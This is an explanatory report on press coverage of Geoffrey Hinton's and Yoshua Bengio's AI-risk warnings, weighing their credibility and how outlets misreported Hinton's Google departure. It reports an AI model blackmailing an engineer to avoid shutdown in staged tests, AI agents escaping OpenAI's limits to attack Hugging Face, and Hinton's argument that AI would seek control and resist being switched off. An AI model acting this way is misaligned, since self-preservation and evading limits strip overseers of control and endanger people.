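# TechCrunch's coverage of Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's warnings about AI

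## TechCrunch, the two scientists and how news reports establish an expert's credibility

TechCrunch is an American online newspaper that covers technology companies, especially startups. It is one of many outlets that have reported the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two computer scientists who helped invent the methods behind today's artificial intelligence (AI). Both now argue publicly that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Few readers can check such a claim themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the speaker, often using only the news report.

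Michael Arrington and Keith Teare launched TechCrunch in June 2005. AOL bought it in 2010 for about $25 million, and Verizon acquired it along with AOL in 2015. In 2021 Verizon sold its media properties to the private equity firm Apollo, which ran them as Yahoo Inc., and in March 2025 Yahoo sold TechCrunch to the investment firm Regent. Besides publishing news, TechCrunch has run Disrupt since 2010, a conference where founders meet investors and 20 young companies compete for a $100,000 prize. From 2007 to 2015 it also operated Crunchbase, a database of startups and their funding rounds.

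In 2011 critics accused TechCrunch of a conflict of interest because Arrington had invested in companies that the site covered. A favourable article can help a startup raise money at a higher valuation, which makes existing shares worth more, so an editor who is also an investor can profit from his own site's praise. The controversy led to Arrington's departure, and other writers, including Paul Carr and Sarah Lacy, left for another outlet. This happened more than a decade before Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public, and it is not evidence about the reporters who covered them.

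A startup outlet's position still matters when it covers the dangers of AI, because many of its readers and conference guests build or pay for AI products, and slowing AI down would slow their own business. Specialist outlets also have ready access to a steady supply of product announcements. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that product stories dominated AI coverage, especially in the two specialist technology outlets in its sample, whose main topics suggested that they avoided societal issues. It attributes this partly to economics, since reporters short of time rely on public relations material. But the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a 2019 factsheet from a journalism research centre in Oxford, links the growing influence of elite sources to the spread of generalist reporters with little expertise in science and technology. Someone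 who covers AI every day should therefore be better placed to question a famous scientist. Neither these tendencies nor TechCrunch's ownership can establish how it handled any particular story.

The text of TechCrunch's articles on Hinton and Bengio was not available for this report. The conclusions here therefore cover what the two men said and did, the grounds for trusting them, and how AI journalism tends to treat experts, but not TechCrunch's wording, emphasis or omissions.

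### Hinton and Bengio

Both men made their names in deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered artificial neural networks. These networks consist of simple connected units, and training changes the strength of the connections until the outputs are close to correct. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for this work. The press calls all three "godfathers of AI", though Hinton is the one most often given the title alone.

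Hinton's best-known paper, which he wrote with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams in 1986, popularised backpropagation. The method works backwards through a network's layers from the error in its output, calculating how much each connection contributed, so that training can correct each one a little. Hinton credits Rumelhart with the basic idea, and Seppo Linnainmaa had proposed the more general mathematical technique in 1970, so reporters who call Hinton its inventor overstate his part. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a network that won a major image-recognition contest and persuaded much of the field that deep learning worked. Google bought their company the next year for $44 million. Hinton then worked at both Google and the University of Toronto until he resigned from Google in May 2023. He shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

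Bengio has taught at the Université de Montréal since 1993, and much of his early influence came from his work on language. A computer can learn from only a tiny fraction of the possible word sequences, so Bengio and his colleagues had a network learn a list of numbers for each word. Words used in similar ways got similar lists, so what the network learned about one word carried over to words like it. In 2014, he, Dzmitry Bahdanau and Kyunghyun Cho published a translation system that learned which words of the original to focus on at each step. Current language models depend on this mechanism, called attention. In November 2025 Bengio became the first AI researcher with more than a million citations on Google Scholar. In 2016 he also co-founded Element AI, a Montreal company that turned AI research into business products and sold its operations to ServiceNow in 2020. He now chairs the International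 AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review of the science, and leads LawZero, the nonprofit laboratory he founded in June 2025.

### Five questions for a report of a warning

Here is an invented sentence about an invented scientist: "Turing Award winner Maria Lund, a pioneer of deep learning who left a large AI company last spring, told a podcast that machines will outthink people within ten years and that governments will fail to control them." A careful reader can ask five questions about it.

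1. What credentials does the report name? There are three here: a prize, a role in the history of the field and a former employer. Anyone can check the prize and the job in a minute, which makes them more useful than "leading expert". A nickname such as "godfather of AI" would establish that Lund is famous and little more.

2. Do the credentials bear on the claim? Her research gives Lund good grounds for a view on what neural networks can learn. Her grounds for the ten-year date are weaker, because building a technology and forecasting it are different skills, and the credential that would help is a record of earlier forecasts. On the competence of governments the Turing Award counts for almost nothing. Yet the sentence opens with the award, and a hurried reader will let it cover everything that follows.

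3. How independent is the speaker? Lund has left the company, so she no longer risks her job by criticising the industry. A reader would still want to know whether she kept shares, advises a competitor, or runs an institute that raises money on the strength of the warning. And a person with nothing to gain can be wrong.

4. Does informed disagreement appear? It doesn't. One line from a researcher of similar standing who expects slower progress, with the reason, would help a reader to judge whether Lund speaks for most of her field or for a part of it. A denial from a company spokesman would be a poor substitute.

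5. Is the report second-hand? Yes: Lund spoke to a podcast host, and the reporter wrote the story from the recording. Nobody at the news outlet asked her what "outthink" means or how confident she is. If she said "could" and the reporter wrote "will", only a reader who goes back to the recording will find out.

### Whom AI reporters treat as authorities

The 2019 factsheet is the fullest count of academic experts in AI news. The researchers used Google Scholar to identify the 150 most cited AI academics in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US, then searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets for mentions of them since 1980. Twelve of the 300 scholars had more than 30 mentions each and together accounted for 64.1% of the total, while well over half of the scholars in each country had none.

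A garbled version of this result is in circulation. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, give the finding as follows: in Britain and America alike, 70% of "the media space" goes to the ten AI scholars with the most citations. The original figure belongs to the ten scholars whom the news *mentioned* most. The ten whom other academics cited most hardly appeared:

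| Group | Share of news mentions, UK | Share of academic citations, UK | Share of news mentions, US | Share of academic citations, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned in the news | 76.9% | 9.1% | 70% | 7.9% |
| Ten most cited by academics | 7.5% | 27.4% | 3.6% | 20.2% |

The percentages also refer only to mentions of the 300 scholars in the sample, not to all of "the media space". The slip matters because it gives the impression that reporters go to the scientists whom other scientists rate most highly. In fact, the Reuters Institute team found no statistically significant relation between citations and mentions.

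Ties to industry did predict mentions. Scholars with such ties made up 16% of the sample and received 64.8% of the mentions. The team's statistical model estimated that they received about 35 times as many mentions in the UK and 21 times as many in the US, with wide uncertainty around both numbers. The direction of cause is unclear, because company press offices promote their researchers, but companies also hire people who are already prominent. Habit also plays a part. Journalists told the team that they go back to people who speak well and answer quickly, and some admitted to lifting quotes from other outlets' articles. One tabloid reporter described the practice as "basically bridging the line with stealing". So an expert who appears in one story is likely to appear in several more, and those stories may all draw on the same interview.

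The sample covered academics in Britain and America, whereas Hinton and Bengio built their careers in Canada. In April 2023, a month before Hinton resigned, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge described their team's analysis of Canadian newspapers from 2012 to 2021 in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*. They named both men among four people whom the media used disproportionately as sources. Bengio was mentioned nearly 500 times in 344 articles, while the most mentioned critical voice, the physicist Stephen Hawking, was mentioned 71 times. Bengio is thus an exception to the British and American pattern, because he ranks at the top in academic citations and is also a frequent news source.

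Dandurand and colleagues saw this as a problem. They argued that computer scientists have devoted their careers to AI and have a vested interest in its success, and that in interviews they advocated building and using it. A warning seems to run against that interest, which is one reason people find the later Hinton and Bengio persuasive. The three researchers were not reassured, even after Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They objected that coverage of the letter dwelt on a distant future and crowded out harms already on record, such as worker exploitation and racism. Their concern was partly about motive and partly about how few people get to set the agenda, and the second objection applies whatever those people say. Their newspaper count ends in 2021, so it reflects Bengio's standing as a media authority before his warnings,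 which he kept when his message changed.

An article's tone is associated with the people it cites. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) coded 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, all from the year to June 2022. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% stressed benefits over costs, compared with 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake. University scientists counted as having a stake if they were developing the product. Among articles that cited former employees of technology companies, 56% mainly stressed costs, though there were only 32 such articles. A reporter writing about a failed product will call different people from one writing about a launch, so the story may influence the choice of sources as much as they influence its tone.

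Reporters also signal authority through labels. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. The articles called industry people simply "AI experts", while one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Under that usage, a scientist who left Google for a university would become an outsider even though his knowledge hadn't changed.

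The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed how the news covered AI, and by the spring of 2023 editors were already receptive to warnings from eminent scientists like Hinton and Bengio. Ryazanov and colleagues gathered 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before the release and the six months after, and used software to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described. The sites went from publishing 132 articles a month to 842. The share of labels that marked a warning tripled, and labels for statements and for leaders also became more common. The team takes the increase in statements as a sign that reporters were quoting experts and officials more, which is plausible, though some of the new "speakers" were chatbots. Two annotators then read 400 sentences that mentioned danger. One judged AI to be the source of the danger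 in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar.

AI journalists do not simply repeat what important people tell them. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between 2020 and 2023 that found more critical reporting than earlier work had assumed. Vicsek and colleagues likewise found little grand language in the three papers they studied, and found that reporters sometimes supplied the criticism themselves when every source in the article had a stake. Nielsen takes a more critical view of the coverage in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, writing that reporting tends to follow industry sources and often takes claims at face value. But he co-wrote the 2019 factsheet, so his overview is not separate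 evidence.

None of these studies names TechCrunch as part of its sample. The Canadian, Manchester, Vicsek and Barakat samples consist of newspapers, and the list of 18 sites that Ryazanov and colleagues used does not include it. The 2019 factsheet gives the number of its outlets but not their names, so TechCrunch may be among them. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of AI risk coverage, drew 12,385 articles from 105 outlets in six countries. The outlets it lists as the largest contributors, which supplied nearly three quarters of the articles, include Wired and Mashable but not TechCrunch. The same researchers' companion study of 27 countries, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), kept only national news sites in order to exclude corporate and technical blogs, and this may have excluded TechCrunch too. TechCrunch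 does appear in *Dream machine* (2026), a work on AI in the creative industries that counts the sites one newsletter linked to over six months. It ranked fifteenth with 17 articles, far behind X and GitHub, but this count does not show how TechCrunch's reporters choose or describe their experts.

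## Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023

On Monday 1 May 2023 the New York Times published an interview in which Hinton, then 75, said he had resigned from Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI. The reporter, Cade Metz, had met him at his home in Toronto the week before. Hinton had given notice in April. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, he also spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, on the Thursday before the article came out, but would not say publicly what they discussed.

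The same day, Hinton objected to the article on Twitter. He wrote that Metz had implied he left Google to criticise it, when he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He added, "Google has acted very responsibly."

The article said that Hinton quit to speak freely about the risks, which is close to his own version. But it also reported that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left, and it placed him in "a growing chorus of critics" who accused those companies of racing toward danger. A reader could easily infer that he left to criticise Google, though the article did not say so outright. The correction concerns his motive, and he withdrew none of his warnings.

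Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied for the company, thanking Hinton for a decade of contributions and saying he would miss him. "We remain committed to a responsible approach to AI," Dean wrote, adding that the company was still learning to understand emerging risks. He did not address any of the specific fears Hinton had raised.

### What Hinton feared

In the short term, Hinton expected a flood of false photos, videos and text, until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". He also worried about jobs, since AI would take over drudge work and perhaps much more. Competition made both problems worse. He said Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, holding back what might cause harm. Then Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Google hurried to release something similar.

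Hinton's long-term fear was that machines would become more intelligent than people. He had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. The Times only outlined the danger, saying that AI systems pick up unexpected behaviour from their data and that people were starting to let these systems run the code they generate. Hinton explained his reasoning more fully in other interviews that week.

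Hinton changed his mind partly because of PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he told Lazarus (2023) in *The godfather of AI*, an interview for the Spectator. Another reason was a comparison between digital and biological learning, which he described in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. Engineers can run many copies of one neural network, train each on different material and then share the changes in connection strength among them all. Hinton likened this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. Humans have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which is far slower.

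The danger comes from subgoals. A system that can act in the world works better if it can break its task into subgoals, so people will give it that ability. More control helps with almost any task, so a capable system is likely to adopt "get more control" as a subgoal, whatever its makers asked it to do. Two days after the Times article, Hinton took the argument further at EmTech Digital, a conference run by MIT Technology Review. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton said a system with no direct means of acting could still manipulate people into acting for it.

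Some parts of this argument have more support than others. Copying a network and merging what the copies learn is engineering, which few people know better than Hinton. He reached the claim that such a system would seek control, and that people would fail to stop it, by reasoning, and he cited no experiment for it in these interviews. He was open about the uncertainty. When Lazarus pressed him for the odds that AI would wipe out billions of people, he first declined to give a number. He then said 50%, based on what he called a "very sloppy" summary of a rule he credited to the philosopher Blaise Pascal, that someone who faces two alternatives and understands very little should say 50%. He was therefore using the figure to express ignorance, and it would be misleading to report it as an estimate under a headline such as "Hinton puts the risk at 50%".

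Hinton was also less sure about policy than his warnings suggest. He told the Times that companies should not "scale this up more" until they understood whether they could control it. The next day he told the BBC, "I don't think we should stop developing this stuff," because he expected more benefits than risks in the shorter term and thought that an American halt would give China a big lead. These views are compatible, since limiting the largest systems is not the same as ending all development, but either quotation alone would give readers an incomplete idea of what he wanted. He also told the BBC that he was an expert on the science, not on policy.

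### Regret and retirement

The Times reported that "a part of him" now regretted his life's work. *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, an online discussion thread from that week, repeats the phrase and what Hinton called "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Lazarus met him in London ten minutes after the Times broke the news and asked whether he had regrets. "I don't really have regrets," Hinton replied. He explained that until very recently the benefits had looked certain and the risks remote, so the decision to work on AI had been wise at the time, though it "may have turned out to be unfortunate". Across the two interviews, Hinton expressed mild and divided regret.

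Hinton's reasons for leaving were mixed. In *Heed the warning signs?*, an Associated Press story published by The Christian Science Monitor, Google confirmed that he had retired after ten years overseeing its research team in Toronto. Hinton also described it as a retirement, telling the BBC, "I'm 75, so it's time to retire," though that description suits a company that would rather not have a famous scientist resign in protest. He told Lazarus that he left because he found technical work harder at his age, wanted to praise Google credibly, and was aware of censoring himself as an employee.

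Later he put more weight on his age. In June 2024 he told interviewers from the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he left "because I was old" but used the opportunity to warn people. A year later, on a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he called retirement the main reason and said he had chosen the exact date so that he could talk freely at the MIT Technology Review conference. These accounts suggest that he left because of his age and timed his departure so that he could speak out, which would make the claim that he quit to warn the world only partly true.

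### What his independence is worth

Hinton told the BBC that he wanted to say some good things about Google, and that "they're more credible if I don't work for Google."

He was right about that, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose nine in ten employees would praise their company's safety record if it deserved praise, and eight in ten would do so even if it didn't. A listener would then learn almost nothing from their praise. If the figures for former employees were six in ten and two in ten, their praise would be three times as likely when the company deserved it as when it didn't, so it would be worth listening to.

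A Google vice-president who warns that his employer's most important technology might wipe out humanity is speaking against his own interest, which tends to make people believe him. Hinton gave up that advantage when he left, but gained the freedom to say everything he thought. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he told MIT Technology Review. He had already voiced some concerns while at the company. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), in Fortune, notes that he told CBS in March that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less and that people would have to think hard about how to control it. He later said Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety. He held back because he felt it was wrong to damage a company that employed him, and outsiders cannot tell how much he left unsaid.

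After leaving, Hinton no longer received a salary from Google, but he still had ties to the industry. He told Lazarus that he talked regularly with his former student Ilya Sutskever, by then chief scientist at Google's rival OpenAI. According to a commentary from the IET, a British engineering institution, there would always have been questions over whom Hinton spoke for if he had stayed at Google, and "there may still be" after his departure.

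In June 2024, Hinton became a board adviser to CuspAI, a startup that uses AI to design materials, including some for capturing carbon, according to *The ‘Godfather of AI’ quit Google a year ago* (Hogg, 2024). In December 2025, Google gave 10 million Canadian dollars for a professorship in his name, which it announced in *We’re celebrating Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel-winning legacy with the University of Toronto*. The university matched the sum, according to its announcement, *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence*. The money will support another researcher, and neither tie existed when Hinton resigned, but a reporter who calls him independent today should mention both. If these ties influence him at all, they would be more likely to soften his warnings than to sharpen them.

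Hinton's forecasting record is mixed, and his independence doesn't make his forecasts right. Commenters in the 2023 thread found that in 2016 he had said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. One commenter judged him mostly right about the software and completely wrong about its effect on the profession. He had also once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he told Lazarus it was now "maybe 20 years, maybe five years". He deserves credit for changing his mind when the evidence changed, though by his own account he had misjudged this question for nearly all of his career.

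### How other outlets reported the news

SiliconANGLE, VentureBeat and Fortune published stories on 1 May that relied on the Times interview. They are included here as examples of second-hand reporting because no available source shows how TechCrunch covered the departure.

The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) gives his field and two facts. Fortune's headline uses the nickname "Godfather of A.I." and says that he "regrets his life's work". The articles differ in other ways too:

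| | SiliconANGLE | VentureBeat | Prakash, for Fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main credentials | Turing Award, 1986 backpropagation paper, 2012 image-recognition model, over 200 papers | "Godfather of AI", work on deep learning, leading role at Google | "Godfather of A.I.", Turing Award, company sold to Google |
| Regret | Not mentioned | Only the "normal excuse" | Stated without "a part of him" |
| Google as "proper steward" | "Until last year" | Not mentioned | No time limit |
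| Hinton's correction | Absent | Praise of Google quoted, denial left out | Absent, though the article says Google acted responsibly |

SiliconANGLE gives the most specific account of Hinton's credentials. VentureBeat overstates one by saying that he led Google Brain, the company's main deep learning group. Google described him as overseeing a team in Toronto, and he told the Edinburgh interviewers that he worked half time. VentureBeat also names Dean as the head of Google DeepMind, but Demis Hassabis held that post.

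The missing correction matters most in VentureBeat's story, because it presents the resignation as part of a growing rift between AI researchers and their employers. It compares Hinton with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two AI ethics researchers who it says were fired by Google after they challenged the company's practices. Hinton's tweet rejected that kind of reading, but VentureBeat quoted the tweet's compliment to Google without the sentence that explained it. SiliconANGLE and Fortune may have published too early to include the correction. SiliconANGLE last updated its story at 1:34 p.m. New York time, and Fortune's is timestamped 1:55.

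Fortune changed Hinton's meaning by omitting the words "until last year". He had praised Google's conduct up to 2022 and then described a race that Google had joined. Fortune's version extends his praise to Google's conduct during the race.

None of the three stories included an interview with Hinton. Prakash asked him for a comment and got no immediate reply. All three carried Dean's statement. Prakash described it as something Dean "told Fortune," although VentureBeat printed the same sentences. A reader of both stories might mistake one press statement for two pieces of reporting.

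Reports that included the correction made other mistakes. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), which the German broadcaster compiled from news agencies a day later, put Hinton's denial near the top. But it then said he had told the Times that AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity", a phrase from the open letter of March 2023, which he had not signed. PhoneArena's *Creator of the tech behind ChatGPT leaves Google with a warning* printed the whole tweet, then said Hinton's role had burdened him with guilt and regret.

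The claim that Hinton regretted his work, stated without qualification, has lasted longest. The BBC used it despite having its own interview with Hinton, and *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) repeated it in Fortune the next day. Three years later, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) still described Hinton as leaving Google "saying he regretted his life's work".

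## Hinton's Nobel Prize and his later interviews

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hinton and John Hopfield of Princeton University for using ideas from physics to build neural networks, mostly in the 1980s. The academy did not mention the dangers of AI in its citation.

The network Hopfield described in 1982 stores patterns and recalls them from damaged versions. Training sets the strengths of its connections so that each stored pattern is a state of low energy. This energy is calculated with the same mathematics that physicists use for magnetic materials. Given a smudged image, the network changes its units step by step until it reaches the stored pattern that fits best, according to Physics Today's *Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024).

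Hinton and his colleagues extended this design into the Boltzmann machine between 1982 and 1985. It learns how probable different patterns are instead of memorising particular ones, and it has hidden units that do not stand for any part of the input. As training makes the patterns it generates resemble the data, the hidden units come to represent features that many examples share. The committee also cited contrastive divergence, which Hinton helped develop in 2002 as a faster way to train a simplified Boltzmann machine. Current language models learn by backpropagation, which was not among the three advances.

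Griffin (2024), in *Nobel Prize in Physics awarded to ‘godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton*, put the prize and the warning that AI "could wipe out humanity" into one headline. Griffin explains in the article that the prize made no reference to the warnings, but someone who read only the headline could think that the academy had endorsed them. Griffin also writes that Hinton spoke "at the ceremony in Sweden", but Hinton had phoned in from a cheap hotel in California. Unlike the stories about Hinton's regrets, the article includes his statement that he would "do the same again", though he feared that more intelligent systems might eventually take control.

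### The remark about Sam Altman

Later that day the University of Toronto held an online press conference. Hinton thanked his mentors and students, then said, "I'm particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman." He meant Ilya Sutskever, who had joined other OpenAI board members in removing Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Hinton later explained that OpenAI had set out to make sure its technology was safe, but that "Sam Altman was much less concerned with safety than with profits". The Associated Press story, which ABC News published as *AI is having its Nobel moment*, quoted OpenAI's reply that it was proud of its "most capable and safest AI systems".

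Hinton's Nobel Prize in physics is not evidence about Altman's motives. His friendship with Sutskever may have given him some inside knowledge, but it also gave him a reason to take Sutskever's side. Hetzner (2024), in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he’s proud*, adds that Sutskever quickly regretted his part in dismissing Altman, who was back within days. Hetzner also mentions complaints about Altman from a former board member and a former leader of a safety team. Both had worked with Altman, so their accounts are better evidence than Hinton's.

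Hetzner's headline in Fortune is about Altman and does not mention the risks of AI, but the article does cover them. Hinton's point that many good researchers expect AI to surpass people within 20 years appears in the tenth paragraph, and his warning that nobody knows whether people could control such a system comes near the end. The ABC News version of the AP story has a more sober headline, about scientists' dependence on the technology industry, and leaves the Altman remark until the second half. Yet it contains less about the risk than Hetzner's article, covering Hinton's fear of losing control in a single clause about why he left Google.

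The next day, Fortune published a very different profile, *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (Confino, 2024), which left Altman out and focused on the warnings. Confino quoted Hinton from earlier interviews with other outlets because Hinton had not responded to his request for comment. He also wrote that Hinton and Hopfield won for "discovering neural networks", although researchers had been building them since the 1950s.

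### What a Nobel Prize can vouch for

Kennedy (2026) describes her Channel 4 News interview with Hinton in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. She asks why anyone wouldn't listen to a man who has devoted his life to the science of AI. People should listen to him, but his Nobel Prize is much better evidence for his understanding of how neural networks learn than for his views on AI timelines or governments.

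In a phone call that night, which Nobel Prize Outreach published in *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton said he hoped the prize might make him "more credible when I say these things really do understand what they're saying". This narrower claim is part of why he fears AI, because a system that understands people is better able to outwit them. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky reject the claim, and Hinton's invention of the Boltzmann machine does not prove them wrong. When asked what would make AI safe, he said he wished he had a simple recipe but didn't.

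Hinton's willingness to risk his reputation is a good reason to think he means what he says, and a better one than his prizes. Before he won the Nobel, his former media handler at Google had advised him that joining the doomsayers could overshadow his other achievements. "The best thing you can do with a good reputation is squander it," Hinton said in Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*.

Yann LeCun, who shares the Turing Award with Hinton, rejects much of the warning. The journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed LeCun in July 2025 and put his views to Hinton the following day, in a session that Digital Watch transcribed as *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). By Thompson's account, LeCun believed that AI as then built could not become very powerful because it learned mostly from text, had no model of how the world works and couldn't plan. He also thought it unlikely to act against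 people's interests unless somebody designed bad intentions into it.

Hinton replied that AI was improving in all those areas. Under the subgoal argument he had made in 2023, nobody would need to design the bad intentions, because an AI agent with a task will work out that it must stay switched on to finish. He cited a language model that had tried to blackmail the engineer who was about to turn it off. Researchers had seen this in staged tests, which showed that a model could choose blackmail but didn't measure how often one would in ordinary use.

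Thompson then brought up a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models broke down on very hard puzzles. Hinton replied that people also give up when a problem is far too difficult, and nobody concludes that they can't reason at all. Thompson reasonably replied that a system that gives up on the hardest problems might also fail at those it would have to solve to do serious harm. "It depends how smart they get," Hinton said. He and LeCun could therefore agree about a particular model's weaknesses and still disagree about its successors.

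Later events have weakened LeCun's case as Thompson presented it. According to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, 虎嗅网, Hinton described in October 2026 how he had given GPT a 30-year-old idea of his for an algorithm. He said that within minutes it had designed an experiment, run the code and reported the results, which would once have taken about a week. Hinton still chose the problem and judged what the results meant, but the rest required planning. The same month Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, referred to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits. The escape suggests that an AI system can cause harm without anyone designing it to, but it is far from showing that such a system could take control from humanity.

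Evidence of this kind can advance the dispute, but having a Turing Award winner on each side cannot. Hinton's Nobel does not settle the dispute either, because the academy was judging his inventions. A reporter can show that eminent researchers disagree by including one who does. In September 2026, CBS News featured Hinton in *AI risks* and also asked Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI programme, whether such warnings should be taken seriously.

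### What Hinton said about AI in 2025 and 2026

Hinton's core argument has hardly changed since 2023, but his timescale has shortened. In July 2025 he worried that the futurist Ray Kurzweil might be right to expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, by 2029. By November 2026 he thought it might come within the next few years, as he told Margaret Hoover on the American television programme *Firing Line*. The Chinese news site 观察者网 published a translation of the interview as *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). According to the translation, he had previously expected superintelligence to take 10 or 20 years. But his range in 2023 was already five to 20 years, so the new forecast is close to the early end of that range.

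His reason for the change deserves more attention than the date. He told Hoover that he had spoken to people inside the large technology companies and found them very worried. Their fears are worth reporting because they have seen systems that the public hasn't. But outsiders can't check what they told him, and their employers benefit when investors believe the technology is about to become extremely powerful. Hinton is passing on other people's judgement here, so a reporter should ask him who they were and what they had seen.

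Hinton's explanation to Hoover of why AI differs from ordinary software was better supported. A programmer normally specifies each step the computer takes. With a neural network, engineers write a program that tells the network how to learn from data, and they only partly know what it has learned. Hinton added that AI systems had begun to make themselves smarter, a job researchers used to do. Kennedy, whose interview was the same month, reports more cautiously that Hinton thinks AI is close to developing its next version without human help.

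Hinton's estimates of the chance of catastrophe do not form a trend, and he told Thompson that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". He gave 50% in 2023 to express ignorance, agreed to about 20% within 20 years in July 2025, and told Kennedy in November 2026 that there was "a significant chance". In between, Constantin gave Hinton's figure as 10% to 20% in the coming decades. The lower figures do not necessarily mean that he had become less worried, because his expected dates were moving closer.

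Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the 10% to 20% figure on a New York Times podcast in September 2026 as "not grounded on science" and added, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Constantin reports that Hinton responded in a Guardian interview published on 13 October. Hinton said he was pointing to a serious risk and that nobody would board a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison explains why a 10% risk would be intolerable, but it isn't evidence that the risk is 10%, so it doesn't answer Huang's objection to the number.

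Huang's remark about the predictions goes too far. Hinton said that rogue AI agents learning to talk to each other had sounded like science fiction a few years ago, "and it's all happened". He has admitted his best-known mistake, the forecast that AI would outperform radiologists within about five years. He told Thompson he was off by roughly "a factor of three", partly because he underestimated how conservative the medical profession is. Taken literally, that correction would move the date from 2021 to 2031, so the revised forecast can't be judged yet. Huang has a large financial interest in the argument, since Nvidia sells the chips companies use to train AI.

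Hinton has become more specific about policy. He spoke at a briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders led for US senators on 16 September 2026, according to a photo caption in KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026). Three weeks later, on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, he backed an idea he had heard at the briefing, that developers should have to prove an advanced AI system is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with a new medicine. 虎嗅网 reports that he thought governments might have only a year or two left to prepare, which is not a prediction of when superintelligence will arrive. In October he also joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

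He doesn't expect AI development to stop and doesn't think it should, because it is too useful in science, medicine and education. But Kennedy places him in the "slow it down, fast" camp. As in 2023, a story that reports only one of these positions will misrepresent him.

### What he said about politicians and companies

In his Guardian interview of 13 October 2026, Hinton warned that people had only "a couple of years" to adapt to AI, and he also attacked Donald Trump. Other outlets chose very different headlines from the interview. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026) used the insult, IBTimes UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026) used his criticism of the president's knowledge, and Constantin's headline combined the phrase "alien beings" with the reply to Huang. Hinton is well qualified to judge whether somebody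 understands AI, but his work on neural networks gives him no special insight into Trump's honesty or mental health.

Some of his political remarks draw on experience. In June 2026 he told Callaway (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton*, that American science was in a dire state because Trump was undermining it. He said that the most revolutionary ideas typically come from graduate students at leading universities, and that the government was making it harder for foreign students to come. Hinton built AlexNet with two graduate students, so he knows how such groups work, though this doesn't make him an authority on American science as a whole.

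His economic claims are further from his field. According to a Fortune headline, Hinton says technology giants can't profit from their huge investments in AI unless it replaces human labour (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*). Whether he is right depends on prices, competition and what customers will pay for, which an economist would be better placed to judge.

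Hinton told Kennedy it was good that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, warned people about its own technology, but he was not convinced by its argument that it should keep developing AI in case China got there first. He told Hoover that letting AI companies regulate themselves, as the US government had proposed, was absurd. 观察者网 ran the Hoover interview under a headline that reads, in translation, "China's understanding of AI is far deeper than the US government's."

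## Bengio's warnings, the International AI Safety Report and LawZero

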